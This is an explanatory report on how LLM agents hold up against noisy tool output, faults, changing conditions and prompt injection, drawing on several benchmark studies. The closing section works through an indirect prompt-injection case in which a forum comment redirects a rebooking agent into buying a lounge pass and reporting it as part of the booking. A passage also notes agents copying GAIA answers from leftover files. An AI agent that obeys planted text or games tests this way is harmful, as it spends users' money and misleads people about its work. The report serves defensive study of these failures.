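# Robustness of AI agents to noisy and hostile input: redundant planners and adaptive memory as defences

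## How an AI agent works and what can disturb it

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads a request, decides on a step, calls other software to carry it out, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or gives up. Agents edit code, manage databases, answer email and book travel. An agent is robust to the extent that it still does the job when the request is muddled, software breaks, circumstances change partway through, or someone tries to mislead it. Robustness matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent acts on its own mistakes. If it misreads something early on, it bases later steps on the error and may end up spending the user's money. Researchers have proposed many defences, including redundant planners, in which several models work on a decision that one model would otherwise make alone, and adaptive memory, a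 store of notes that the agent revises as results come in.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the mechanism: software that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on the output, for instance by calling a function, and puts the results into the next prompt. NIST's description is the most useful of the three for studying robustness, because most of what can go wrong enters through the next prompt.

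### One task, step by step

A traveller writes to an agent: "The airline cancelled my 9:40 flight to Vienna tomorrow. Get me there for a 4 pm meeting, for at most €150 extra."

The program places this request in the model's context, which is the text the model receives each time it runs. The context also includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, such as flight search, the airline's booking system or the traveller's email account.

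The agent then makes a plan. The *planner* is the model, or the model call, that decides which steps the agent takes next. Here it might propose to find the old booking, search for flights that land before 3 pm, check the fare and baggage rules of each, book the best one and email the confirmation. Some agents write the whole plan at the start, and others revise it after every result. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls these static and dynamic planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from *execution*, the carrying out of the plan. An agent with a perfect plan can still make mistakes in execution, such as copying down the wrong flight number.

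To search for flights, the model writes the name of the search tool with some arguments (origin, destination, date). Ordinary code then runs the search and pastes the results into the context as text. Suppose three flights come back, leaving at 7:05, 11:15 and 15:30. The planner drops the 15:30, which lands too late, and decides to look up the baggage rules for the 11:15.

Before moving on, the agent saves a note in *memory* that this airline waives the change fee after a cancellation, but only through its disruption page. Jiang and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, which holds material from the current task, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. The context serves as short-term memory. The note belongs in long-term memory, where the agent can find it if another flight is cancelled. The loop now starts again with the baggage check, and the planner's input has grown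 to include the request, the plan, the search results and the note.

### Where disturbances enter

The request, the tool result and the note all reach the model as text, and each of them is a way in for trouble.

| Disturbance | Does anyone choose it? | Does it seek the worst case? | In the rebooking task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User noise | Usually not | No | The traveller writes after midnight, so "tomorrow" could mean either of two days |
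| Tool noise | No | No | The search results omit baggage rules, or list arrivals in the wrong time zone |
| Fault | No | No | The booking system times out, or the planner returns a garbled plan |
| Changing conditions | Nobody aims them at the agent | No | The 11:15 sells out between search and booking |
| Attack | Yes | Often | A page the agent reads contains an order to send the passenger's passport details to a stranger |

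The two kinds of noise come from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which sorted logs of real exchanges between users and agents. User noise includes ambiguous instructions, instructions that contradict earlier ones, irrelevant detail, drifting topics, and "boundary probing", in which users deliberately test what the agent knows. Because boundary probing is deliberate, the table says "usually". Tool noise includes incomplete, erroneous, misleading and bloated responses, as well as calls that fail outright. Failed calls are also faults, so the two categories overlap.

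Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong part of the system's internal state, and a failure as wrong service that the user can see. If a flight search times out, the timeout is the fault. Suppose the program then hands the planner an empty list, and the planner treats this as meaning that no flights exist. The agent's context now contains an error, and if the agent tells the traveller to take the train, it has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system overwrites them or never uses them, and most defences work by catching an error before it causes one. Avižienis and colleagues also count attacks as faults, malicious ones from outside, but this report uses "fault" only for unintended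 breakdowns so that the comparison with attacks is easier to follow.

Changing conditions can disturb an agent even when its tools work and the request is clear. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) mentions revised rules and policies, which an agent may keep ignoring because it learned the old ones. Some agents also have trouble with changes that a person would find trivial, such as an airline switching its date format or reordering the fields in its search results.

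The attack in the table is a *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material the agent will read so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. NIST calls this version indirect because the text comes through a third party's web page, email or document. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to language models working on text with no formal way to tell instructions from data, so the traveller's request and the planted order arrive in the same stream. An attacker who reaches the long-term memory can leave a false note that causes damage in a later task, when the attacker need not be present.

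Whether a disturbance is hostile and whether it is designed to be the worst case are separate questions. An attacker who pastes the same generic message everywhere is hostile but isn't searching for the most damaging one. Wang and colleagues do search for damaging noise, but without hostile intent. They tune a noise generator to hurt one strong reference agent as much as possible while keeping every task solvable, then freeze the generator and apply it to all the agents under test. The resulting noise is harsher than random noise would be.

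The difference between searching for harmful disturbances and drawing them at random is easiest to see when the disturbances are numbers. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) built three disturbers for an agent that manages congestion on a simulated power grid. The agent was trained by trial and error and contains no language model. The first disturber mimics broken sensors. It picks a reading at random, sets it to zero a fifth of the time and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor, and leaves it wrong for half an hour on average. The second changes the readings at every step, by at most 10% each, in whatever direction makes the agent's best action look least attractive. The third learns by trial and error when and how to interfere. A test with the random disturber alone measures average performance, which can be excellent even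 when rare inputs cause disasters. If one phrase in ten million makes the rebooking agent pay a stranger, noise will practically never produce it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. NIST therefore uses "accuracy" for average-case performance and "robustness" for worst-case performance, a stricter usage than in most of the literature on noise.

### Holding up and coming back

Tjhay and colleagues also distinguish robustness from resilience, which people often confuse. *Robustness* is maintaining performance during a disturbance, and *resilience* is recovering it afterwards. They measure robustness partly by how much reward the agent loses under disturbance. They measure resilience partly by the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves from the start of the disturbance, so a deep dip and a slow recovery both worsen the score.

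Suppose the flight search goes down for ten minutes. A robust agent finds the 11:15 on another site and books it during the outage. A resilient agent may make no progress until the tool comes back, but then it discards its conclusion that no flights exist and searches again. An agent can have either property without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes trained agents that recovered well from odd starting positions but failed under steady noise. Others coped with steady noise but could not recover from an unfamiliar state, often because they had rarely encountered one in training.

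Recovery also takes extra work. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), which covers agents that control a physical or simulated body, measures the extra work needed to return to acceptable execution relative to the work that remained when the disturbance struck. In a simplified version of this measure, a rebooking agent that has ten steps left and takes five extra steps to recover scores 0.5. Usage of "resilience" varies, though, and Avižienis and colleagues list it simply as a synonym for fault tolerance.

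### Three measures

The usual measure of robustness to noise, faults and changing conditions is the *robustness ratio*, which is accuracy under the disturbance divided by accuracy without it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute it separately for faults, harmless changes in the environment and rewordings of the request. They cap it at 1 and leave out attacks. If an agent completes 80 of 100 rebookings under normal conditions and 60 when tools time out, its ratio is 60/80, or 0.75.

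The ratio doesn't measure how well an agent performs overall. An agent that drops from 40 to 36 scores 0.9, but it is still a worse choice for handling a ticket than an agent with a lower ratio that scores higher under disturbance. The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. An agent with an 80% success rate will finish about 16 of 20 tasks, give or take two, so a ratio of 0.9 from 20 tasks may be due to chance. Capping the ratio at 1 biases it slightly downward, because the cap lowers the results of lucky runs and leaves unlucky ones unchanged.

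Two numbers are needed to measure how an agent performs under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, so their travel setting, with 20 user tasks and 7 attacker's goals, has 140 cases. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Utility under attack* is the share in which it completes the user's task correctly with no hostile side effects. Suppose an agent carries out the attacker's order in 14 cases, completes the user's task without hostile side effects in 91, and does neither in the remaining 35. Its attack success rate is 10% and its utility under attack is 65%. If it solves 16 of the 20 user tasks when nobody attacks, its ordinary utility is 80%.

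Neither the attack success rate nor the share of ordinary tasks solved is a reliable measure of robustness on its own. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but solves no tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter cut attack success against one model to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks solved fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several attacks on each case and count a success if any works, which is closer to facing an attacker who picks the best attack for each target.

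### Why long tasks are fragile

If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then t steps all succeed with probability p^t. At 99% per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. Sinha and colleagues solve for the task length at which success falls to a given rate s, and get ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, an agent at 90% per step can manage about 7 steps, an agent at 99% about 69, and an agent at 99.9% about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

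The formula assumes that p stays constant, that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions for illustration, then test how models depart from them. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of the small models in this experiment, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, which corresponds to an average of about 95.5% per turn. Per-step accuracy fell as the task went on.

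Part of the decline came from the length of the context. To isolate the rest, the researchers altered the record of earlier answers and found that the more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Making the models larger did not fix this. The problem went away, at least for the Qwen3 models, when they were allowed to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy then stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

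This dependence does harm mainly when the first mistake is repairable, because the agent is then least reliable when it has something to repair. If the first mistake already ruins the task, later ones hardly matter. Dependence can also help. Suppose one rebooking in a hundred fails at every step because the booking system is down, while the other 99 run perfectly. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 99% of tasks also succeed, rather than the 37% expected if steps failed independently.

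Recovery changes the calculation even more. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they spread, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Some errors cannot be repaired. The agent can repeat a bad search, but it may not get its money back for a non-refundable ticket. *LEAD* (2026) treats the lack of recovery as the main bottleneck in long chains of simple steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) offers a chain of 196 dependent tool calls that together compute a checksum as evidence against the pessimistic reading of the formula. With 99% success per step and no repair, a chain of that length would succeed about 14% of the time. The method included having the model repeat its exact arithmetic several times and keep the most common answer.

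### Two defences

*Redundancy* means having more parts than the job needs, so that an error in one need not make the whole system fail. Avižienis and colleagues describe the common form as performing the same computation through several channels, at once or one after another. With *redundant planners*, two or more planners work on the same decision. For example, three planners might each choose a flight to Vienna, and the program books the one that gets at least two votes. Alternatively, a second planner might check the first one's choice against the €150 limit, or wait in reserve until the first returns nonsense. Xing and Lin propose using redundancy to cross-check an agent's conclusions and to keep a system running when a planning module fails, with more redundancy when the stakes are higher.

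*Adaptive memory* is a store outside the model that the agent writes to, reads from, revises and prunes based on results. It changes what the model reads without changing the model itself. According to Jiang and colleagues, the designer must decide how to structure the notes, what to keep and when, how to find the right note later, and how to work it into the planner's reasoning. In the rebooking example, the agent saved a note about the disruption page. A month later it looks up the note, tries the page and finds that the airline has moved the fee waiver to its phone app. An agent with adaptive memory replaces the old note and may also record the date it last checked, whereas an agent that only adds notes would now hold two that disagree.

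## How noise, faults and changing conditions degrade agents

Redundant planners require more model calls, and adaptive memory needs upkeep. Whether these defences are worth using depends on how much worse an agent performs without them, and two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree about that. Wang and colleagues found that agents lost about a fifth of their accuracy to noise, and that failing tools did the most damage. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that most agents lost almost no accuracy when tools failed, but did lose accuracy when someone reworded the request. Most of the disagreement comes from how each group produced its disturbances.

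### Noise tuned to do harm

Wang and colleagues corrupted what the agent reads in existing benchmarks. In τ²-Bench, the agent holds a customer-service conversation, and both it and the customer can use tools. VitaBench covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are sets of search questions that require facts from several documents. These questions involve no user, so the researchers added only tool noise to them.

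To choose the noise types, the researchers labelled the problems in their logs by hand, counted them, and kept those that were both common and harmful. In one example, a traveller asks how many suitcases her reservation allows. In the clean version, the lookup returns an economy ticket with one bag. In the noisy versions, it fails with a "service unavailable" error, omits the cabin class, or reports first class and three bags. It may also add a remark that passengers on similar routes often bring extra bags free, or surround the answer with timestamps and log numbers. User noise is milder; in the contradictory version, the traveller says she thinks the allowance is either one or three bags.

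The noise generator that writes these corruptions is itself a language model. To tune it, the researchers left its weights alone and searched only for the most harmful instructions θ:

θ* = argmax L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to G(x; θ) being solvable

Here x is whatever the agent was about to read, G(x; θ) is the corrupted version, A is a strong reference agent (the paper names OpenAI's o3), and L is how much worse A performs. The solvability condition still allows hard cases. When the record shows three bags instead of one, nothing in it reveals the error, so the agent can detect it only by checking another source.

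The researchers kept each benchmark's test of the final result and added a test of the agent's path to it. They score each step 1 if it is consistent with the task and 0 if noise has diverted it, then multiply these scores together with the score for the final result. A single bad step therefore makes the overall score zero, which keeps lucky guesses from counting as successes. An agent that acts on bad data, notices, and repairs everything also scores zero, so the path test measures robustness but not resilience.

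The researchers ran 24 models, several of them both with and without *reasoning*, meaning long written working before each answer. They used a quarter of the τ²-Bench and VitaBench tasks and 500 search questions, and ran each task four times. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average, with falls of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-Bench and 16.8% on the search questions. Judging by the underlying scores, these falls are relative, so an agent that solved 50% of its tasks would drop to about 40%.

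| Model on τ²-Bench | No noise | Tool noise | User noise | Ratio, tool noise | Ratio, user noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| o3, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

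Although the noise was tuned against o3, o3 kept a larger share of its τ²-Bench accuracy under tool noise than any other model. Noise that harms the performance of a strong agent seems to harm that of weaker agents more.

Averaged across models, tool noise cut accuracy on τ²-Bench by about 35% and user noise by about 11%. The gap was much smaller on VitaBench, at about 24% for tool noise and 19% for user noise. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a model has learned from enough human writing to guess what a muddled customer means, but cannot guess the contents of a reservation. They also suggest that some of the user noise may have been weakened before it reached the agent, because the customer is played by a language model, which is hard to control.

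Some types of noise did far more harm than others. Among the user noises, contradictory instructions did the most harm and ambiguous ones did fairly little. Among the tool noises, outright failures did the most harm, lowering the average score to 0.31, while incomplete and bloated responses did less.

The effect of noise also depended on when the researchers injected it. They tried early, midway and late in the task, and most models performed worst when the noise came midway. They argue that by then an agent has gathered enough context to act confidently, so it accepts a corrupted result as fact. Earlier it is uncertain and therefore cautious, and later it has few choices left to get wrong. In the rebooking task, a wrong arrival time would do most harm after the agent has chosen an airline but before it has paid.

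They looked for signs of this in the models' *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In 50 sampled runs without noise, entropy fell as the agent approached a solution. User noise raised it at the first step, and tool noise kept it high from the middle of the run on. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since high entropy could equally be a result of a run already going wrong.

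### Random faults and reworded requests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps, and τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the group kept the remaining 26. They ran every task five times under normal conditions and then applied their three disturbances.

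For the first disturbance, code placed between the agent and its tools injects a fault into each call with probability 0.2. Most of the faults are explicit errors: timeouts (30%), server errors (25%), rate-limit errors (20%) and network errors (15%). The remaining 10% are truncated, malformed or empty replies.

For the second disturbance, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One GAIA-style example is a request for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its paraphrases begins "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" The third disturbance changes the format of the tools' inputs and outputs.

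Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the ratios averaged over both benchmarks. Under faults, 12 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or higher. When requests were paraphrased, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 and averaged about 0.86, so a typical agent lost about one success in seven.

Paraphrases did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton's table *Robustness on GAIA* lists paraphrase ratios as low as 0.60 among 12 agents. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading has little room to spread on τ-bench, because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few sequences of tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step depends on what it finds.

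Some of the loss may come from the paraphrases themselves. GPT-4o was told to preserve all the information, but the only reported filtering removed leftover formatting and paraphrases under ten characters. Paraphrases can also make a task easier. For example, another version of the Eiffel Tower question names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

While preparing the final version of the study, the Princeton researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, either in a file left in their working directory or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that copies answers will look robust to almost anything. The researchers blocked access to the answers and fixed a bug that had made the agent fail every task involving a spreadsheet. The table of 12 agents probably predates these fixes, so its exact values are less reliable than the overall pattern.

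Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model a ratio of 1.00 under both faults and paraphrase, and 0.92 under format changes. With only 26 airline tasks, small differences mean little. From a starting accuracy of 79.5%, a ratio of 0.92 is a loss of fewer than two tasks.

Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, is an extreme example of a weak agent with a high robustness ratio. In Princeton's results on τ-bench (airline, clean), it has an overall robustness of 0.98 but solved only 20.5% of the tasks, probably the easiest ones.

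### Do tool failures matter?

Wang and colleagues found tool failures to be the most destructive kind of noise, while agents in the Princeton study barely lost accuracy to them. The models' ages don't explain the difference, because Claude 3 Haiku had a fault ratio of 1.00 in the Princeton study and is older than most of the models Wang and colleagues tested. The clearest comparison is GPT-5.2, which both groups ran. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it a fault ratio of 1.00, but it kept only 75% of its accuracy under tuned tool noise on τ²-Bench, even though it had the benefit of reasoning there.

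Wang and colleagues found that outright failures were the most harmful type of error, even though they are easy to recognise. Agents' vulnerability to errors therefore can't be explained only by their mistaking errors for valid answers.

The better explanation is in how Rabanser and colleagues inject their faults. When their code turns a call into a fault, it does not hand the failure to the agent straight away. It first retries up to three times, and the retries succeed with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail. The chance of that for any one call is

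0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So retries cut the share of calls that reach the agent as failures from 20% to about 2%. In a task with ten tool calls, the agent has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 89% without retries. An agent that sees a failure can call the tool again, and the second call will nearly always work.

The high fault ratios therefore mostly measure how well retries work. A few lines of ordinary retry code, with no language model involved, handle most random and temporary faults. Retries are already a simple form of redundancy, so a second planner would add little against these faults.

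Tuned noise is different because it can hit the call that matters and block the fact the agent needs. The solvability rule means some route to the answer still exists, but the agent has to look for it. Real outages lie between the two tests. A brief network error behaves like the Princeton faults. A booking system that stays down all afternoon is closer to tuned noise, and retrying every tenth of a second won't help.

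*ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures an agent's reliability as a function R(k, ε, λ), where k is how many repeated runs the agent must get right, ε is how strongly the test perturbs the request, and λ is how severe the tool faults are. This function can show where performance starts to break down, which a single fault rate can't. For example, an agent might tolerate careless wording and failing tools separately but break down when both occur, and separate measurements would miss this. The benchmark counts a run as correct if it leaves the system in the right final state, regardless of the agent's wording along the way.

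### Does reasoning help?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness to noise are not closely related, and that reasoning models are often less robust. In the runs they examined, reasoning models tended to treat noise as a meaningful clue and build an elaborate argument around it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers have cleaned too thoroughly. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than other models, though their measure of reliability also includes consistency between runs and how well a model predicts its own failures.

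The published scores from the first study only partly support its conclusion. Averaged over both kinds of noise, reasoning models lost about 20% of their accuracy on τ²-Bench, compared with 25% for the other models. On VitaBench, the losses were 19% and 24%. Reasoning models lost more only on the search questions, 22% compared with 18%.

These groups contain different models, so a fairer comparison uses the eight models tested both with and without reasoning. Under tool noise on τ²-Bench, six of them kept a larger share of their accuracy with reasoning on, and the two Gemini models kept a slightly smaller share. On the search questions, the eight kept about 79% of their accuracy on average, with or without reasoning.

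Reasoning seems to help somewhat when the agent deals with a customer and a database, and to make no clear difference in search. The rationalising that the researchers saw may well be real, but it doesn't outweigh the benefits in these averages. The accuracy that remains under noise also matters when choosing a model. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved more τ²-Bench tasks under tool noise than GPT-4.1 solved without noise.

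### When things change partway through

The Princeton format test comes closest to measuring how agents handle a changed environment. On τ-bench, it renames the tools' fields (from "flight_number" to "flightNumber", for instance), switches from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock, and wraps each reply in an extra layer of structure. The agent must also use new parameter names when it calls a tool. Code translates these names back before execution, so the underlying booking system never changes. The 15 agents' ratios, again averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, and most were above 0.9.

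This tests whether an agent can work with unfamiliar formats, which current agents mostly can, but not whether it notices that something it learned earlier is no longer true. Rabanser and colleagues say that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use, and that database migrations, new tool versions and shifting document layouts are missing. *ReliabilityBench* includes one of these, drift in the structure of tool responses, among its injected faults.

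Both large studies also keep the facts of each task fixed, so noise may hide the true baggage allowance but never changes it. In the rebooking task, however, the 11:15 sells out between the search and the booking. The search result was correct when the agent read it, so checking it for errors would find nothing. The agent has to consider how old the result is and whether availability could have changed since. An outdated note in long-term memory causes the same problem across tasks.

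The contradictory instructions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark come close to this, because they include users who say one thing early on and something incompatible later. To an agent, a user who contradicts herself can look the same as one who has changed her mind. The agent should follow the latest instruction if she has changed her mind, but ask her what she wants if she has contradicted herself. These instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise, which suggests that agents are poor at deciding which parts of their context still hold, though the scores don't separate the two cases.

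### Damage the agent does itself

An agent can also damage its own input. If it makes a mistake while editing a document, the next edit starts from the damaged version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how this damage builds up when nobody checks the work.

Nobody has a correct twentieth version of an edited document to compare a model's work against, so the experiment used edits that can be undone. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into a file for each category of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result has the same content as the original. Each pair of edits is called a round trip. The experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and ran each edit in a fresh session.

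The benchmark covers 52 fields of work, from Python code and accounting to recipes, weaving patterns and crystallography, and uses real documents. Each field has its own program that extracts the content and compares it with the original. The recipe program, for example, deducts points if 200 grams of butter becomes 800, but not if it is written as 0.2 kg. Each model also received some related files it did not need, as would often happen at work.

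All 19 models lost content. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%, while the average across all 19 models was about half. In Python, however, 17 models finished with essentially no loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98%, the researchers' standard for readiness, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Most round trips did little damage and a few destroyed a lot, so the decline in single runs was less steady than the average suggests. Drops of ten points or more in one round trip accounted for at least 80% of each model's total loss. Such a drop occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Stronger models made fewer of these large errors, and made them later, but were no better at avoiding small ones.

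A checker that caught only the large errors would prevent most of the damage, but it wouldn't be trivial to build. Legitimate edits also change much of the document, and the best models tended to alter content wrongly where weaker ones deleted it. Counting the entries before and after an edit would catch a deletion but miss a wrong sum.

The losses grew more slowly than simple compounding would predict. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% after the first round trip. At that rate, ten round trips would leave 56%, but the model preserved 71.5%. Content that survives one edit may be more likely to survive the next. Most documents had fewer than ten different tasks, so some edits were repeated, which probably also slowed the losses. The fresh sessions may have helped too, because the models never saw a record of their own mistakes. Seeing such a record lowered accuracy in the running-total experiment by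 Sinha and colleagues. The decline continued when Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits, with GPT-5.4 falling to 58.7%.

Small disadvantages also grew with the length of the job. Removing the unneeded files improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Redundant information was one of the milder kinds of noise in Wang and colleagues' test, but that test used much shorter jobs. Early scores were generally a poor guide to final ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 finished at 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1%.

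Laban and colleagues ran four of the models as agents with tools to read files, write files and execute code. After 20 edits, the models scored about six points lower on average with the tools than without them. The agents mostly rewrote files themselves when they could have edited them with a program, and they had to read two to five times as much text. The agent software was basic, so better software might reverse the result.

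The design is demanding because the model must also reverse its edits, which few people ask for, and it can lose points on the reversal even after a good first edit. The agent also has no saved copy of the original to compare against, which most offices would have.

These results are also going out of date quickly. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, two versions that Laban and colleagues say are 16 months apart. The newest models in the Princeton study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in April and May 2026. They were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but the study found that on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. Later models will probably have higher absolute scores, but it is harder to predict whether they will lose a smaller share of their score under disturbance.

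### Training agents on noise

Extra planners and adaptive memory are built around the model and leave it unchanged. The alternative is to train the model itself to cope with noise. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in *Learning to Act under Noise*.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. For each task, the model makes 64 attempts. Another model grades each attempt, and the grade becomes a reward r. The training signal for an attempt is its *advantage*, which is how much better it did than the others:

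A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

Chen and colleagues added noise to up to half of the attempts at each task. The noise was ambiguous, contradictory or redundant user behaviour, and tool results that were missing, truncated, misleading or bloated. They computed the mean score (μ) and standard deviation (σ) separately for the clean and noisy attempts. If all 64 attempts shared one average, clean attempts would tend to score above it just because their conditions were easier, and the model would learn less about handling noise.

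Training starts without noise. The researchers then track the gap in success rate between clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks. When the gap for a type of noise falls below five percentage points, they make that noise harsher and more common.

They tested the results on τ²-Bench and VitaBench, with and without the noise from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Since any training on such tasks improves a model, the fair comparison is with GSPO, the standard training method that theirs builds on. The figures below are averages over six kinds of task for Qwen3-32B.

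| Qwen3-32B | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Average robustness ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 0.76 |
| Trained without noise (GSPO) | 35.9% | 27.5% | 0.78 |
| Trained with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% | 0.87 |

Ordinary training made the model better at everything but barely changed the ratio. Training with noise raised the ratio and improved accuracy by nearly five points under noise and nearly two points without it. In airline tasks with noise, accuracy rose from 39% to 46%. In the hardest category, travel bookings on VitaBench, it rose only from 7.5% to 9.5%. Qwen3-8B gained a little less, about four points under noise.

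The method needs a mixture of clean and noisy attempts to work well. On noisy delivery tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 11.75% before training, 16% after ordinary training without noise and 21.5% after the full method. With noise in every training attempt, it scored only 13.25%. Removing the gradual schedule lowered the score only to 20%. A developer who breaks the tools at random throughout training could therefore end up with a weaker agent than training without noise would produce.

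After training, Qwen3-8B made 11.4 tool calls per noisy retail task, down from 13.9, and wrote answers about twice as long. The amount of reasoning hardly changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that fuller answers reduce the need for further tool calls, which would mean part of the gain comes from communicating better with the user.

Given these gains, redundant planners or adaptive memory on a model of this size would have to add more than five points under noise, or add something on top of training, to justify running them on every task. But the gains may overstate the benefit of training. Largely the same team built the training method and the benchmark, and the noise in training falls into almost the same categories as the noise in the test, so the results don't show how the model would handle a new kind of disturbance. Both models are also small and started from low scores, so it's unclear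 how much a frontier model would gain. And many developers rent their models through an interface that doesn't allow this kind of training, which leaves them only defences built around the model.

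## How hostile text redirects an agent's plan

Prompt injection can change an agent's goal, and the agent then applies all its skill to the attacker's task. Noise does not change the goal, even when researchers tune the noise to do harm. An agent that reads a garbled baggage rule, for example, is still trying to get the traveller to Vienna.

The attack works because the model receives the developer's rules, the traveller's request and any web page the agent opens as a single sequence of text. The agent's software puts markers between these parts, and developers train models to give the developer's and user's words priority over a tool's output. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and a model trained to respect them can still fail to do so. A language model has no separate channel for data, unlike a database, which can receive a command and its data separately and will then never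 run the data as a command.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a tool result wouldn't work either. If the airline's website tells passengers with cancelled flights to rebook through the disruption page, a good agent follows that instruction, even though it comes from a third party. An attack differs in who wrote the text and whether it serves the traveller, and the agent has to judge both largely from the text itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces every attack on the tool layer in the surveyed literature to "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives a stranger's text the authority that belongs to the person it works for.

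### From a forum comment to an unwanted purchase

The rebooking agent has found its three flights and is looking up the baggage rules for the 11:15. It opens a travel forum, where someone who earns commission on lounge passes has posted a comment. The poster words it like part of the booking procedure and claims that passengers on this route need a lounge pass before a changed ticket becomes valid.

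The agent's code pastes the page into the context, and the planner runs again. The comment is recent and relevant, and it appears to describe a condition for the planner's next step. The planner therefore revises its plan to buy the pass before booking the flight. It calls the payment tool, and the code, which checks only that the agent has permission to buy things, pays €40.

The €40 purchase also counts against the traveller's €150 limit, so the agent may reject the 11:15 flight and choose a worse one. At the next step, the purchase appears in the context as part of the agent's own plan, with little to show that it came from a stranger's comment. The agent then tells the traveller that the trip is booked, with lounge access included. Retry code and format checks don't detect the problem because every tool worked and every reply was well formed.

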